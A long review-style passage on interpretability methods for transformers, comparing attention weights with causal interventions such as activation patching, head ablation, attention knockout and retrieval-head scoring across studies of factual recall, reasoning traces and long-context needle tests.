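The most extensive recent work on this question begins with *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues published in July 2026. It describes a set of directions in the residual stream whose contents a model can report. Mazaheri (2026) summarises its main findings in *Gathered, Not Admitted*. A hidden quantity is more strongly present in these directions when the task requires the model to use it flexibly. Some attention heads relay the contents between positions, and ablating those heads disrupts behaviours that depend on the relay.

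These findings do not establish that heads move a concept because a task needs it, or that the model then uses it. According to Mazaheri, the relay experiments did not vary what the task required. They also ablated the heads at every position, so they could not distinguish between what a head brought from other positions and what it wrote using the current position's own vector.

Mazaheri tests the connection in open models in a single-author preprint from August 2026. Each prompt contains a table that pairs four languages with letters, followed by a passage in one of the languages and a question. One question asks which letter is paired with the passage's language, which the model has to work out because the passage never names it. A control question asks whether the passage contains a question mark, which doesn't require identifying the language.

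To measure how readable the language is at the end of the question, Mazaheri uses the Jacobian lens, an extension of the logit lens. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The lens first multiplies it by a matrix that estimates how, on average, changes at that layer affect the final residual stream:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

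It then ranks the vocabulary as the logit lens does, and the measure is how high the name of the language ranks.

In Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, the lens ranked the language higher for the symbol question than for the control question, although the model answered 94% of both correctly. A single linear probe could still identify the language from the vectors for either question, with 57.5% accuracy on the control question and 80.8% when the question asked for the language directly, compared with 9% for probes fitted to shuffled labels. The vectors therefore contained some information about the language even when the task didn't require it, in a form that the lens ranked lower.

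Mazaheri next tested whether attention moves information about the language to the end of the question. One layer at a time, he patched in vectors from a prompt whose passage was in a different language, then measured how far the name of the new language rose in the ranking three to five layers later. Patching the residual stream at layer 39 raised the name 25 to 38 times as much, on a logarithmic scale of ranks, as patching at any tested layer below 36.

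Patching only the attention output of layer 39 had 85% of the effect of patching the residual stream, while patching the layer's feed-forward output had the opposite effect. Patching the attention output had about a sixteenth as much effect on the control question as on the symbol question. Mazaheri concludes that attention gathers the language at the end of the question, and that it does this far more when the task needs it. This is much stronger evidence that a layer's heads moved a concept than a correlation would be.

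The experiments did not locate where the heads read the language from. Patching the last twelve tokens of the passage changed almost nothing at the end of the question, perhaps because the other tokens still identified the original language. Attention weights were also of little help. At layer 39, 23 of 24 heads attended more to the passage when the task required knowing the language, but so did 21 and 20 of the 24 heads in two layers that gathered little information about it. The typical shift in attention was 1.9 times as large at layer 39 as in three comparison layers, but the largest shift was only 1.16 times as large.

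Mazaheri then compared how far a patch moved the readout with how far it moved the answer. Each prompt in a pair had its own table of letters, so a successful patch should make the model look up the new language in the original table. The result would be a specific wrong answer that the model could not copy from the other prompt. Across 80 pairs, he patched the residual stream at layer 39, the layer's attention output, or the output of one of its heads.

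| Measure | Result for the three patches |
|---|---|
| Rise in the new language's rank, in powers of ten | 1.63 to 1.83 |
| Rise in the predicted answer's lead over the other wrong answers | 0.35 to 2.56 |
| Pairs in which the patch produced the predicted answer | 29 (residual stream), 1 (attention output), 0 (one head) |

The three patches moved the readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Judged by the readout alone, they would have seemed about equally important. Across individual pairs, the shift in the readout correlated only weakly with the effect on the answer (0.08 to 0.27).

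Part of the difference may arise because replacing the residual stream removes whatever lower layers had added about the original language at those tokens, whereas replacing one layer's attention output does not. But in a separate test, replacing all the tested attention and feed-forward outputs from layers 36 to 42 together also changed the answers little. Mazaheri notes that outputs replaced together may be inconsistent with one another.

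The readout still has some meaning, because the concept's direction contributes to the answer. When he removed the new language's direction from the patched residual stream, the predicted answer became 19–46% less frequent, depending on the layer and how he had paired the prompts. Removing a random direction of the same strength had almost no effect. However, the size of a readout shift does not indicate how much a component contributes.

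The comparison of the three patches comes from one model, one task and one pairing of prompts. The choice of pairing can greatly change which components have significant effects. In a second task, which involved tracking objects as they swapped places, between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects under each of four pairings, but only 14 did under all four. Nearly all of the results that changed with the pairing were for individual heads.

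### Where attention and effect come apart

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared attention with patching in a much smaller model. Elliptic curves are equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and a curve's rank describes the size of its set of rational solutions. Konda trained two-layer transformers to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 using the first 128 numbers of a sequence calculated from each curve. The numbers at prime positions in this sequence determine all the others. The transformers classified about 99% of the curves correctly.

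In the model that Konda examined most closely, position 11 received the most attention in one first-layer head, with a weight of 0.101, but was not among the ten positions with the largest patching effects. Position 31 had the largest effect but a weight below 0.01. All the effects were small. Patching position 31 recovered only 3.4% of the logit difference between a curve of rank 0 and one of rank 1. Information from position 31 could also reach the output through other heads or other positions. The result is good evidence against ranking positions by one head's attention, but it doesn't show that the model uses information it never attends to.

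*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (Santana and Vico, 2026) found that the text the model attended to most had no visible effect. Santana and Vico gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks with a tool that always failed. After repeated attempts, the model received a technical message, a supportive one or a scrambled version of the supportive one. They varied whether the coherent messages used the first person and recorded how often the model gave up. They also measured attention from the model's last 50 tokens to the message, averaged over the heads of one layer.

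| Message | Words | Attention to the message | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Supportive, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Supportive, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Supportive, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

Santana and Vico attribute the order of the attention figures to how surprising the words are. For the four coherent messages, length is a simpler explanation. The figures must be totals over each message, because a head's weights sum to 1 and could not average 0.25 or more over dozens of tokens. Longer messages can therefore receive more total attention, and these four rank in the same order by attention and by length. Length doesn't confound the comparison between the first-person supportive message and its scrambled version, since both contain the same words. Scrambling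 raised attention and removed the effect on behaviour.

Representation didn't predict behaviour either. The model's vectors were similar on seven of eight emotion probes after the two coherent supportive messages, but the model gave up in 36% of tasks after one message and 14% after the other. These results come from one small model. The probes were also trained on short stories, so they may not measure the same thing when the model uses a tool.

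*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added concept vectors of varying strength to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. As the added vector became stronger, attention from the last token of the prompt to the altered positions rose. But it rose in much the same way for the 20 concepts the model detected most often and the 20 it detected least often.

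Ablating any one attention layer had little effect on detection, whereas ablating the feed-forward part of layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. The attention figures are averages over all heads, so a few important heads could go unnoticed, and other attention layers might compensate when one is ablated.

Kendiukhov ranked the 324 attention heads in Geneformer, a single-cell model, by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another. He then tested how removing heads affected the model's ability to identify which genes change when researchers suppress a given gene. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 "regulatory" heads never lowered the score significantly, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Removing the regulatory heads changed the model's internal outputs much more than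 removing random heads did, so the intervention was not simply too weak.

The ablation test may be less demanding than it sounds. Its starting score of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov reports for predictions made directly from the attention weights of layer 13. If the ablations used the same score, they tested whether those weights changed, and removing parts of later layers could not have changed them. This would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. It is safer to conclude only that a head's resemblance to known gene regulation did not predict how much removing it changed this score.

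### What the correlation is good for

Correlations are useful for choosing which heads to test. A large model has thousands of heads, and patching each one at every position takes a lot of compute. In the indirect-object study, the researchers used attention patterns to form hypotheses about what the heads might be doing, then designed tests for them. Attention can also reveal broad patterns when its details mislead. In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across Konda's 50 models, prime positions received more attention than the others, as expected from the mathematics of the sequence.

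A very small attention weight is often more conclusive than a large one. The vector a source contributes through a head can be no longer than the attention weight times the length of the longest transformed value. If the weight is 0.01 and no transformed value is longer than 20, the contribution has a length of at most 0.2. If the sum of these limits over all heads is negligible, the current position cannot have received much directly from that source, although information could still have arrived through an intermediate token.

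Researchers can also rule out some of the other explanations by comparing prompts of the same length within one layer, and by correlating attention with the change in the concept's strength across that layer instead of its total strength afterwards. In model B, this change is 0 on every prompt, so the correlation disappears. None of these checks shows whether the answer depends on the concept.

A researcher who only wants to make predictions may not need to know the cause. If attention to a source reliably correlates with how strongly the current position represents a concept, the researcher can estimate one from the other, even in model B. The estimate may fail on prompts where that relationship changes. For example, if another layer supplied the concept in model B and the source were missing from the prompt, the attention weight would be 0 but the current position would still represent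 the concept.

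## Testing whether retrieved information is used

To test whether an answer depends on information that a head retrieved, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. These interventions differ in what they change and what they leave alone, so similar results can support different conclusions.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Retrieved information is necessary for an answer if the model stops giving that answer when researchers remove the information from an otherwise normal run. It is sufficient if the model gives the answer when researchers add the information to a run that lacked it. Both are usually matters of degree, so researchers measure the change in the answer's probability or in the difference between two logits.

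*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes how activation patching tests whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a model's behavior. Noising tests necessity by running the model on the original prompt but replacing the component's output with its output from an altered prompt. Denoising tests sufficiency by running the model on the altered prompt but inserting the component's output from the original prompt.

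Copying in a head's output from another prompt and removing the head can give different results, even in a very simple model. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives an example with two heads. Suppose a positive score produces answer A and a negative score produces answer B. On one prompt each head contributes −0.5, so the score is −1 and the answer is B. On another prompt each contributes +1, so the score is 2 and the answer is A. Copying one head's output from the second prompt into the first raises the score from −1 to 0.5, which changes the answer to A. Removing one head from the first prompt raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays B.

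Patching either of the two heads changes the answer, but ablating either one does not. Khemais points out that the effect of patching depends on how much a head's contribution differs between two prompts, whereas the effect of ablation depends on how large the contribution is on one prompt.

### What each intervention changes

In most of these interventions, components in later layers recompute their outputs in response to the change, unless the researchers freeze them.

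| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | What a clear effect supports | What could explain no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Weights from the current position to chosen sources become 0 in chosen layers | Vectors at the sources, and what other positions read from them in the first blocked layer | The answer depends on direct reading from those sources in those layers | The information arrived in other layers or through other positions |
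| Zero ablation of a head | The head's output becomes 0 | Earlier layers and the other heads in the layer | The answer depends on the head's output, possibly on a part that is the same for every prompt | Other heads carry the same information, or later components compensate |
| Mean ablation of a head | The head's output becomes its average over many prompts | As for zero ablation | The answer depends on how this output differs from the average | As for zero ablation |
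| Patching a head's output | The output comes from another prompt | As for zero ablation | The head carries something that differs between the prompts and affects the answer | The prompts do not differ in the relevant information, or other heads still supply the original |
| Patching only the attention pattern | The weights come from another prompt, or are set by hand | The head's values | The answer depends on where the head attends | The positions hold similar values |
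| Patching only the values | The values come from another prompt | The head's attention weights | The answer depends on what the head carries from those positions | The head gives those positions little weight, or other heads supply the information |
| Path patching | One later component receives a changed output from the head | Other routes from the head to the answer | The head affects the answer through that route | The effect takes another route |

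*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, which sets the match scores for chosen positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. According to the paper, setting the values to zero, as another group had done, effectively blocks information in the same way.

Setting a position's value to zero and knocking out attention to it can change a head's output differently. Zeroing an attention sink's value changes little because the value is already small, but knocking out the sink redistributes its attention weight to the other positions. If the sink had 0.9 of the attention, the other positions' weights grow tenfold. An effect of knockout can therefore come from the head reading more strongly from those positions.

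The name of an intervention does not always make clear what it changes. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes its intervention as mean-ablating heads, but the procedure gives every available position the same attention weight and leaves the values unchanged. This tests whether it matters where the head attends, since the head still outputs an average of the values at those positions.

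Tigges and colleagues patched only the values in their experiment on commas, and Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the indirect-object circuit.

### Blocking attention in factual recall

Geva and colleagues used knockout on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They call "Beats Music" the subject, and the remaining words express the relation. They tested a version of GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). For each model they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

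"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" reports experiments that stop the last position from attending to the subject tokens, to the other tokens or to itself. Information blocked in one layer might already have reached the last position in a lower layer, so the experiments block nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. This makes such leaks less likely but does not rule them out.

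Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence. The researchers conclude that the last position takes in the relation first and then uses it to get the right fact from the subject.

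"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" applied a vocabulary readout at the subject's last token to see what its vector contained. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens were related to the subject, judging by words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Cancelling the updates from early feed-forward layers at that token reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. The feed-forward layers thus add many facts about the subject to the vector before attention moves information from it to the last position.

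Geva and colleagues then checked whether the attention output at the last position already encoded the model's answer. They counted an extraction event when the answer was the top token in a readout of one layer's attention output. In GPT-2, 68.2% of prompts had at least one such event, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The claim that attention extracts the fact in about 70% of cases comes from this result. The figure measures what the attention output represents, so it can't by itself establish that the model needed that output.

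Repeating the count with knockouts shows which positions the extraction depends on.

| Positions the last token could not attend to | Prompts with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| All except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |
| Itself | 39.4% |
| The last subject token | 37.7% |
| All non-subject tokens, including itself | 31.5% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% |

Extraction was more common when the last token could attend only to itself and the last subject token than when the researchers blocked attention to just one of those two positions. This is good evidence that those two positions hold much of the relevant information. But every knockout in the table reduced extraction by at least a third, so part of each drop may be a general effect of disturbing attention.

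The heads did more than copy an answer from the subject's vector. The answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in a readout of that vector, but ranked first in the attention output in an extraction event. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's value and output matrices mapped a subject token to the answer. The answer "Apple" appears nowhere in the prompt, so "retrieval" here includes knowledge from the model's learned weights.

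### Factual recall in newer models

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 672 facts that all their main models recalled correctly (*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, 2025). They also adapted knockout to Mamba models, which lack ordinary attention but whose calculations can be written as weights between pairs of tokens. In both GPT-2 and the Mamba models, cutting the connection from the subject to the last position hurt factual recall most in the upper-middle layers.

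GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral depended strongly on the relation tokens in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. The result for the subject is therefore fairly general, but the order in which relation and subject information arrives depends on the architecture.

In one knockout experiment on Mamba-1, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this. The model seems unlikely to suppress a nearly certain answer in normal processing, so the knockout may have created a state that never otherwise occurs.

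Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, changed the account of factual recall in another way. They worked with GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared two interventions on the same component at the last position. One set its output to zero and the other replaced it with the output from a different prompt. If $Y$ is the right answer's logit minus that of a wrong answer, the effect of swapping is

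$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\right]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

In GPT-2 Small, swapping the output of the first feed-forward layer had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it, with both effects measured the same way. For example, GPT-2 normally completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When the layer's output was swapped for its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Swapping ranked this layer first in importance among the 24 attention and feed-forward layers, while three standard importance measures ranked it 9th to 13th.

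To find out what each layer carried, Guo and colleagues chose pairs of prompts with the same subject, the same relation or neither.

| What the two prompts shared | Effect of swapping the first feed-forward layer | Effect of swapping the tenth attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Relation | 0.081 | little changed |
| Subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |

Swapping the attention layer's output between prompts with the same subject had little effect, so that output mainly carried information tied to the subject, as Geva's account would predict. The early feed-forward layer mainly carried information tied to the relation. This may involve little retrieval from earlier tokens, because prompts with different relations often end in different words, such as "by" and "in", and the first feed-forward layer at the last position can read that word directly.

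### Comparing attention with two causal measures

Factual prompts are short, but a model solving a maths problem may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and attend back to any of them. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of finding the important sentences in such reasoning. They used 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences, that DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for 10 problems. Half of the solutions were wrong.

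The resampling method generated 100 continuations that replaced each sentence and 100 that kept it. Comparing the two sets shows how the sentence changes the final answer and later reasoning. The method counted only replacements with a different meaning, to avoid comparing a sentence with a paraphrase of itself.

The attention method used "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. A sentence scored highly if these heads attended to it strongly from much later in the text. The suppression method blocked attention to a sentence in every head and layer, then measured how token predictions in later sentences changed.

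In one solution, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, then decided in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal, which led to the right answer, 19. Sentence 13 had the highest importance in the solution when measured by resampling. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence did not show the role of sentence 13, because the calculation it started was not yet complete.

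Across the 20 solutions, the three methods agreed only weakly.

| Measures compared | What they scored | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | sentences | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | sentences | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | pairs of sentences | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |

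Attention and resampling correlated positively in 18 of the 20 solutions, and suppression and resampling in 19. Bogdan and colleagues call the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. But a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to identify the important sentences in a single solution from attention alone.

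The two causal measures also agreed weakly with each other, so their low agreement with attention doesn't mean that they are right and attention is wrong. Suppression leaves the written text in place, so later sentences can still build on calculations that the suppressed sentence started. Resampling lets all the later text change. A sentence could therefore have a large effect under resampling even if few later tokens need to read it directly. The closer agreement for nearby sentences fits this explanation.

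A sentence's attention score also depends on its position. A later sentence competes for attention with more preceding sentences, but it is closer on average to the sentences that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues did not find that this invalidated their results, but they corrected for it only minimally.

The researchers also tested the receiver heads by ablating them on 32 problems. The intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Removing 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of all heads, lowered accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% after removing control heads from the same layers. With 256 heads removed, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, and removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads were more important than other heads only when the researchers removed a very large number. The test does not show whether they matter because of the sentences they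 attend to.

### Why a null result can mislead

A head can be useful even if removing it barely changes the answer. Suppose it adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute the difference to self-repair, which they define as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

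$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on factual prompts and found that later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. In several model families, the model partly compensated for this change in many later-layer heads, an effect known as self-repair.

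The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the change after ablation. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Large effects in opposite directions can therefore average out to nearly zero.

Some of this repair happens without any other head or feed-forward layer responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits increase. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$, and no other component responds,

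$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With an original logit of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair. They trace another part of it to small sets of neurons in feed-forward layers that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote. When the head's output is missing, these neurons erase less.

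The type of ablation matters too. For the 2% of tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, normalisation increased the remaining logits in 91% of cases after replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% after replacing it with the head's average output and 100% after replacing it with zero. Zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping to predict that token.

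Redundancy can also produce a null result without self-repair. In Khemais's example, neither head changes its output when the other is ablated, but the answer stays the same because one head is enough to keep the score negative. In both cases, ablating heads together can reveal effects that single ablations miss.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) makes the search for backup components more systematic. It first removes a set of heads known to matter, then ranks other components by how much the effect of ablating each one grows. Before those heads are removed, a backup component that does little may look like an irrelevant one. The method recovered the known backup heads of the indirect-object circuit, and the paper also applied it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

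### Why a positive result can mislead

An intervention may change the answer because it damages the model generally. Setting a head's output to zero creates a condition that rarely occurs during training, and no ordinary prompt makes every head stop attending to one sentence. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for attention suppression. Replacing the output with an average may not solve it, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that there may be no real input that produces the average. If similar changes to unrelated heads or positions do as much damage, the result is poor evidence that the model used the information under study.

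Patching from a real prompt produces a realistic output for one component, but it combines that output with a residual stream from another prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising equals the effect of denoising plus an interaction, which depends on what the rest of the model is processing. Let $Y(a, a')$ be the score when the rest of the model processes prompt $a$ and the component's output comes from prompt $a'$. If $a$ is the original prompt and $b$ the altered one, then

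$$\underbrace{Y(a,a) - Y(a,b)}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(b,a) - Y(b,b)}_{\text{denoising}} + \text{interaction}$$

In the indirect-object task, the two patching tests gave very different estimates of the importance of one name mover head in GPT-2 Small. Inserting the head's output into the altered run helped a great deal (a denoising effect of 2.575), but corrupting it in the original run did little harm (a noising effect of 0.294). The interaction was −2.281.

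By contrast, induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that detect duplicate names had denoising effects close to zero, but all nine ranked among the 26 most important heads under noising. Their output helps only when later heads are also processing information from the original prompt.

The choice of altered prompt affects how serious this problem is. When prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the altered indirect-object prompt contained three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Similar prompts keep the interaction small, but they can leave out the difference that some heads respond to. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped only the names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

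The effect of corrupting a group of heads is also hard to predict from the effects of corrupting single heads. Corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference when the circuit was intact and lowered it when the circuit was corrupted.

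Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching only one direction within a vector can change a model's behaviour through a direction that the model does not normally use. Khemais notes that such a misleading result can pass the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency.

Patching can make a model seem to use a concept that it doesn't use. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional representation is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0 before patching, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher patches the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a prompt with the vector (1, 0) into one with the vector (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the output changes only because the second coordinate is now 1.

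Patching the whole vector would expose the mistake here, because (1, 0) still has 0 in the coordinate that later layers read. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The two groups disagree about when to reject an explanation based on a direction, and a successful patch alone does not settle that question.

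### What a careful ablation requires

Some errors come from the code that performs the intervention. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) identifies one in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2. To ablate a head, the program set a slice of the attention layer's final output to zero, as if each slice came from one head. But the output matrix has already mixed the heads together by that point, so each slice contains contributions from many of them. The correct method sets the head's output to zero before it is multiplied by this matrix.

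Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057. The methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer because it can change even when accuracy does not. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its accuracy. On simple addition it got 0% right, so its accuracy could not fall.

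To avoid choosing heads because of chance results, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100. Two sets of controls each used 1,000 random draws of five heads, one from the whole model and the other from different heads in the same layers as the selected five.

| Heads removed | Average fall in log-probability on new copying prompts |
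|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

A fall of 0.412 means the probability is about a third lower. None of the random draws in either set produced as large a fall, so the p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws. Removing these five heads therefore reliably hurts copying, and hurts it more than removing comparable heads does.

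That does not show that the heads specialize in copying. Huang also measured how much more the ablation hurt copying than addition. The difference was 0.139 for the selected heads and averaged 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078, based on the random draws). In a larger test with 500 examples, planned before Huang saw its results, the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family.

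Another reason for caution is that three of the five heads are in GPT-2's first layer, so they cannot be induction heads, which depend on a head in a lower layer. They may supply something that copying needs, or removing them may disrupt many tasks. Huang did not repeat the test by replacing the heads' output with its mean or with output from other prompts, so some of the effect could also come from setting the output to zero.

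## Retrieval heads in long contexts

When a model answers a question about a long document, the relevant sentence may be tens of thousands of tokens away. Researchers have ranked attention heads in this setting by where they attend, by what they output, and by how much worse the answers get when the heads are removed. These rankings overlap only partly, and how much they differ depends largely on whether the model can copy its answer from the text.

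### The needle test and the original score

Most of these studies use a needle-in-a-haystack test. Researchers insert one sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text, the haystack, and ask the model a question whose answer appears only in the needle. For example, the needle might recommend eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The model couldn't have learned this in training, so a correct answer must come from the needle.

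Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the test to find what they called retrieval heads. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if its largest attention weight falls inside the needle, on that same token. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which head $h$ gets credit and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, then

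$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. They describe the score as the frequency of copying, but it uses only attention weights and the generated token, so a head whose output was zero could still score 1.

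In models from four families, 3–6% of heads passed the threshold, while 45–73% scored exactly 0. Wu, Wang and colleagues added in the 2025 version of their paper that only 0.1–0.8% scored above 0.5. A base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of its further-trained versions, so later training seems to reuse the same heads. Scores from different families were almost uncorrelated, but this means little because heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer.

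Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every tested model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. With a few retrieval heads masked, the models reproduced only part of the needle, such as the park but not the sandwich. With more masked, they gave fluent but made-up answers. In these cases, the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the text, an attention sink.

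Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on questions about recent news articles. Its F1 score was 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked, compared with 56.7 with 50 random heads masked. With 100 heads masked, the scores were 32.3 and 55.4. On reasoning problems, masking retrieval heads hurt performance when the model wrote out its steps but had little effect when it answered immediately, presumably from what it had learned in training.

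### Heads that retrieve only at some steps

Averaging over whole answers can hide changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same rule to each generated token separately and called a head active if it got credit at that step. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active per step on average, but 238 were active at least once.

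Lin and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, to compare the active heads with a fixed list. The similarity was 0.35 for a list of the 20 heads with the best average scores and 0.12 for a list of 100. They conclude that even a longer fixed list leaves out most of the active heads.

The overlap figures suggest that different heads are active at different times, but mostly within a group that an average score can identify. Sets of 13 and 20 heads with a similarity of 0.35 share eight or nine heads, about two-thirds of the 13 active heads. If all 13 were on the list of 100, the similarity would still be only 0.13, because the other 87 heads on the list lower the score. A similarity of 0.12 therefore means that the list of 100 contained nearly all the active heads.

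The ablation result is stronger. At each step, Lin and colleagues ran the model normally, noted the active heads, masked them and generated the token again. This hurt performance much more than masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list. When they masked up to 20 active heads per step, accuracy fell from 1 to 0, even though 4.5 to 7 heads from the top 20 became active to compensate. The comparison favours the active heads, because Lin and colleagues chose them using the token the model was about to generate, while some of the fixed heads were idle at that step.

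The model's final vector at one step also predicted which heads would be active two steps later, with a canonical correlation of 0.915. Lin and colleagues interpret this as internal planning, but a model copying a sentence in order could produce the same correlation without planning, because its place in the sentence determines the next few tokens.

### Retrieval across languages

The original score requires the attended token and the generated token to be identical, so it fails when a model reads in one language and answers in another. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) relaxed this requirement. They usually gave the model a text and needle in English and had it answer in another language. A second language model then matched each generated token to its counterpart in the needle, and a head got credit if its largest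 attention weight was on that counterpart. Patel and colleagues call high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads.

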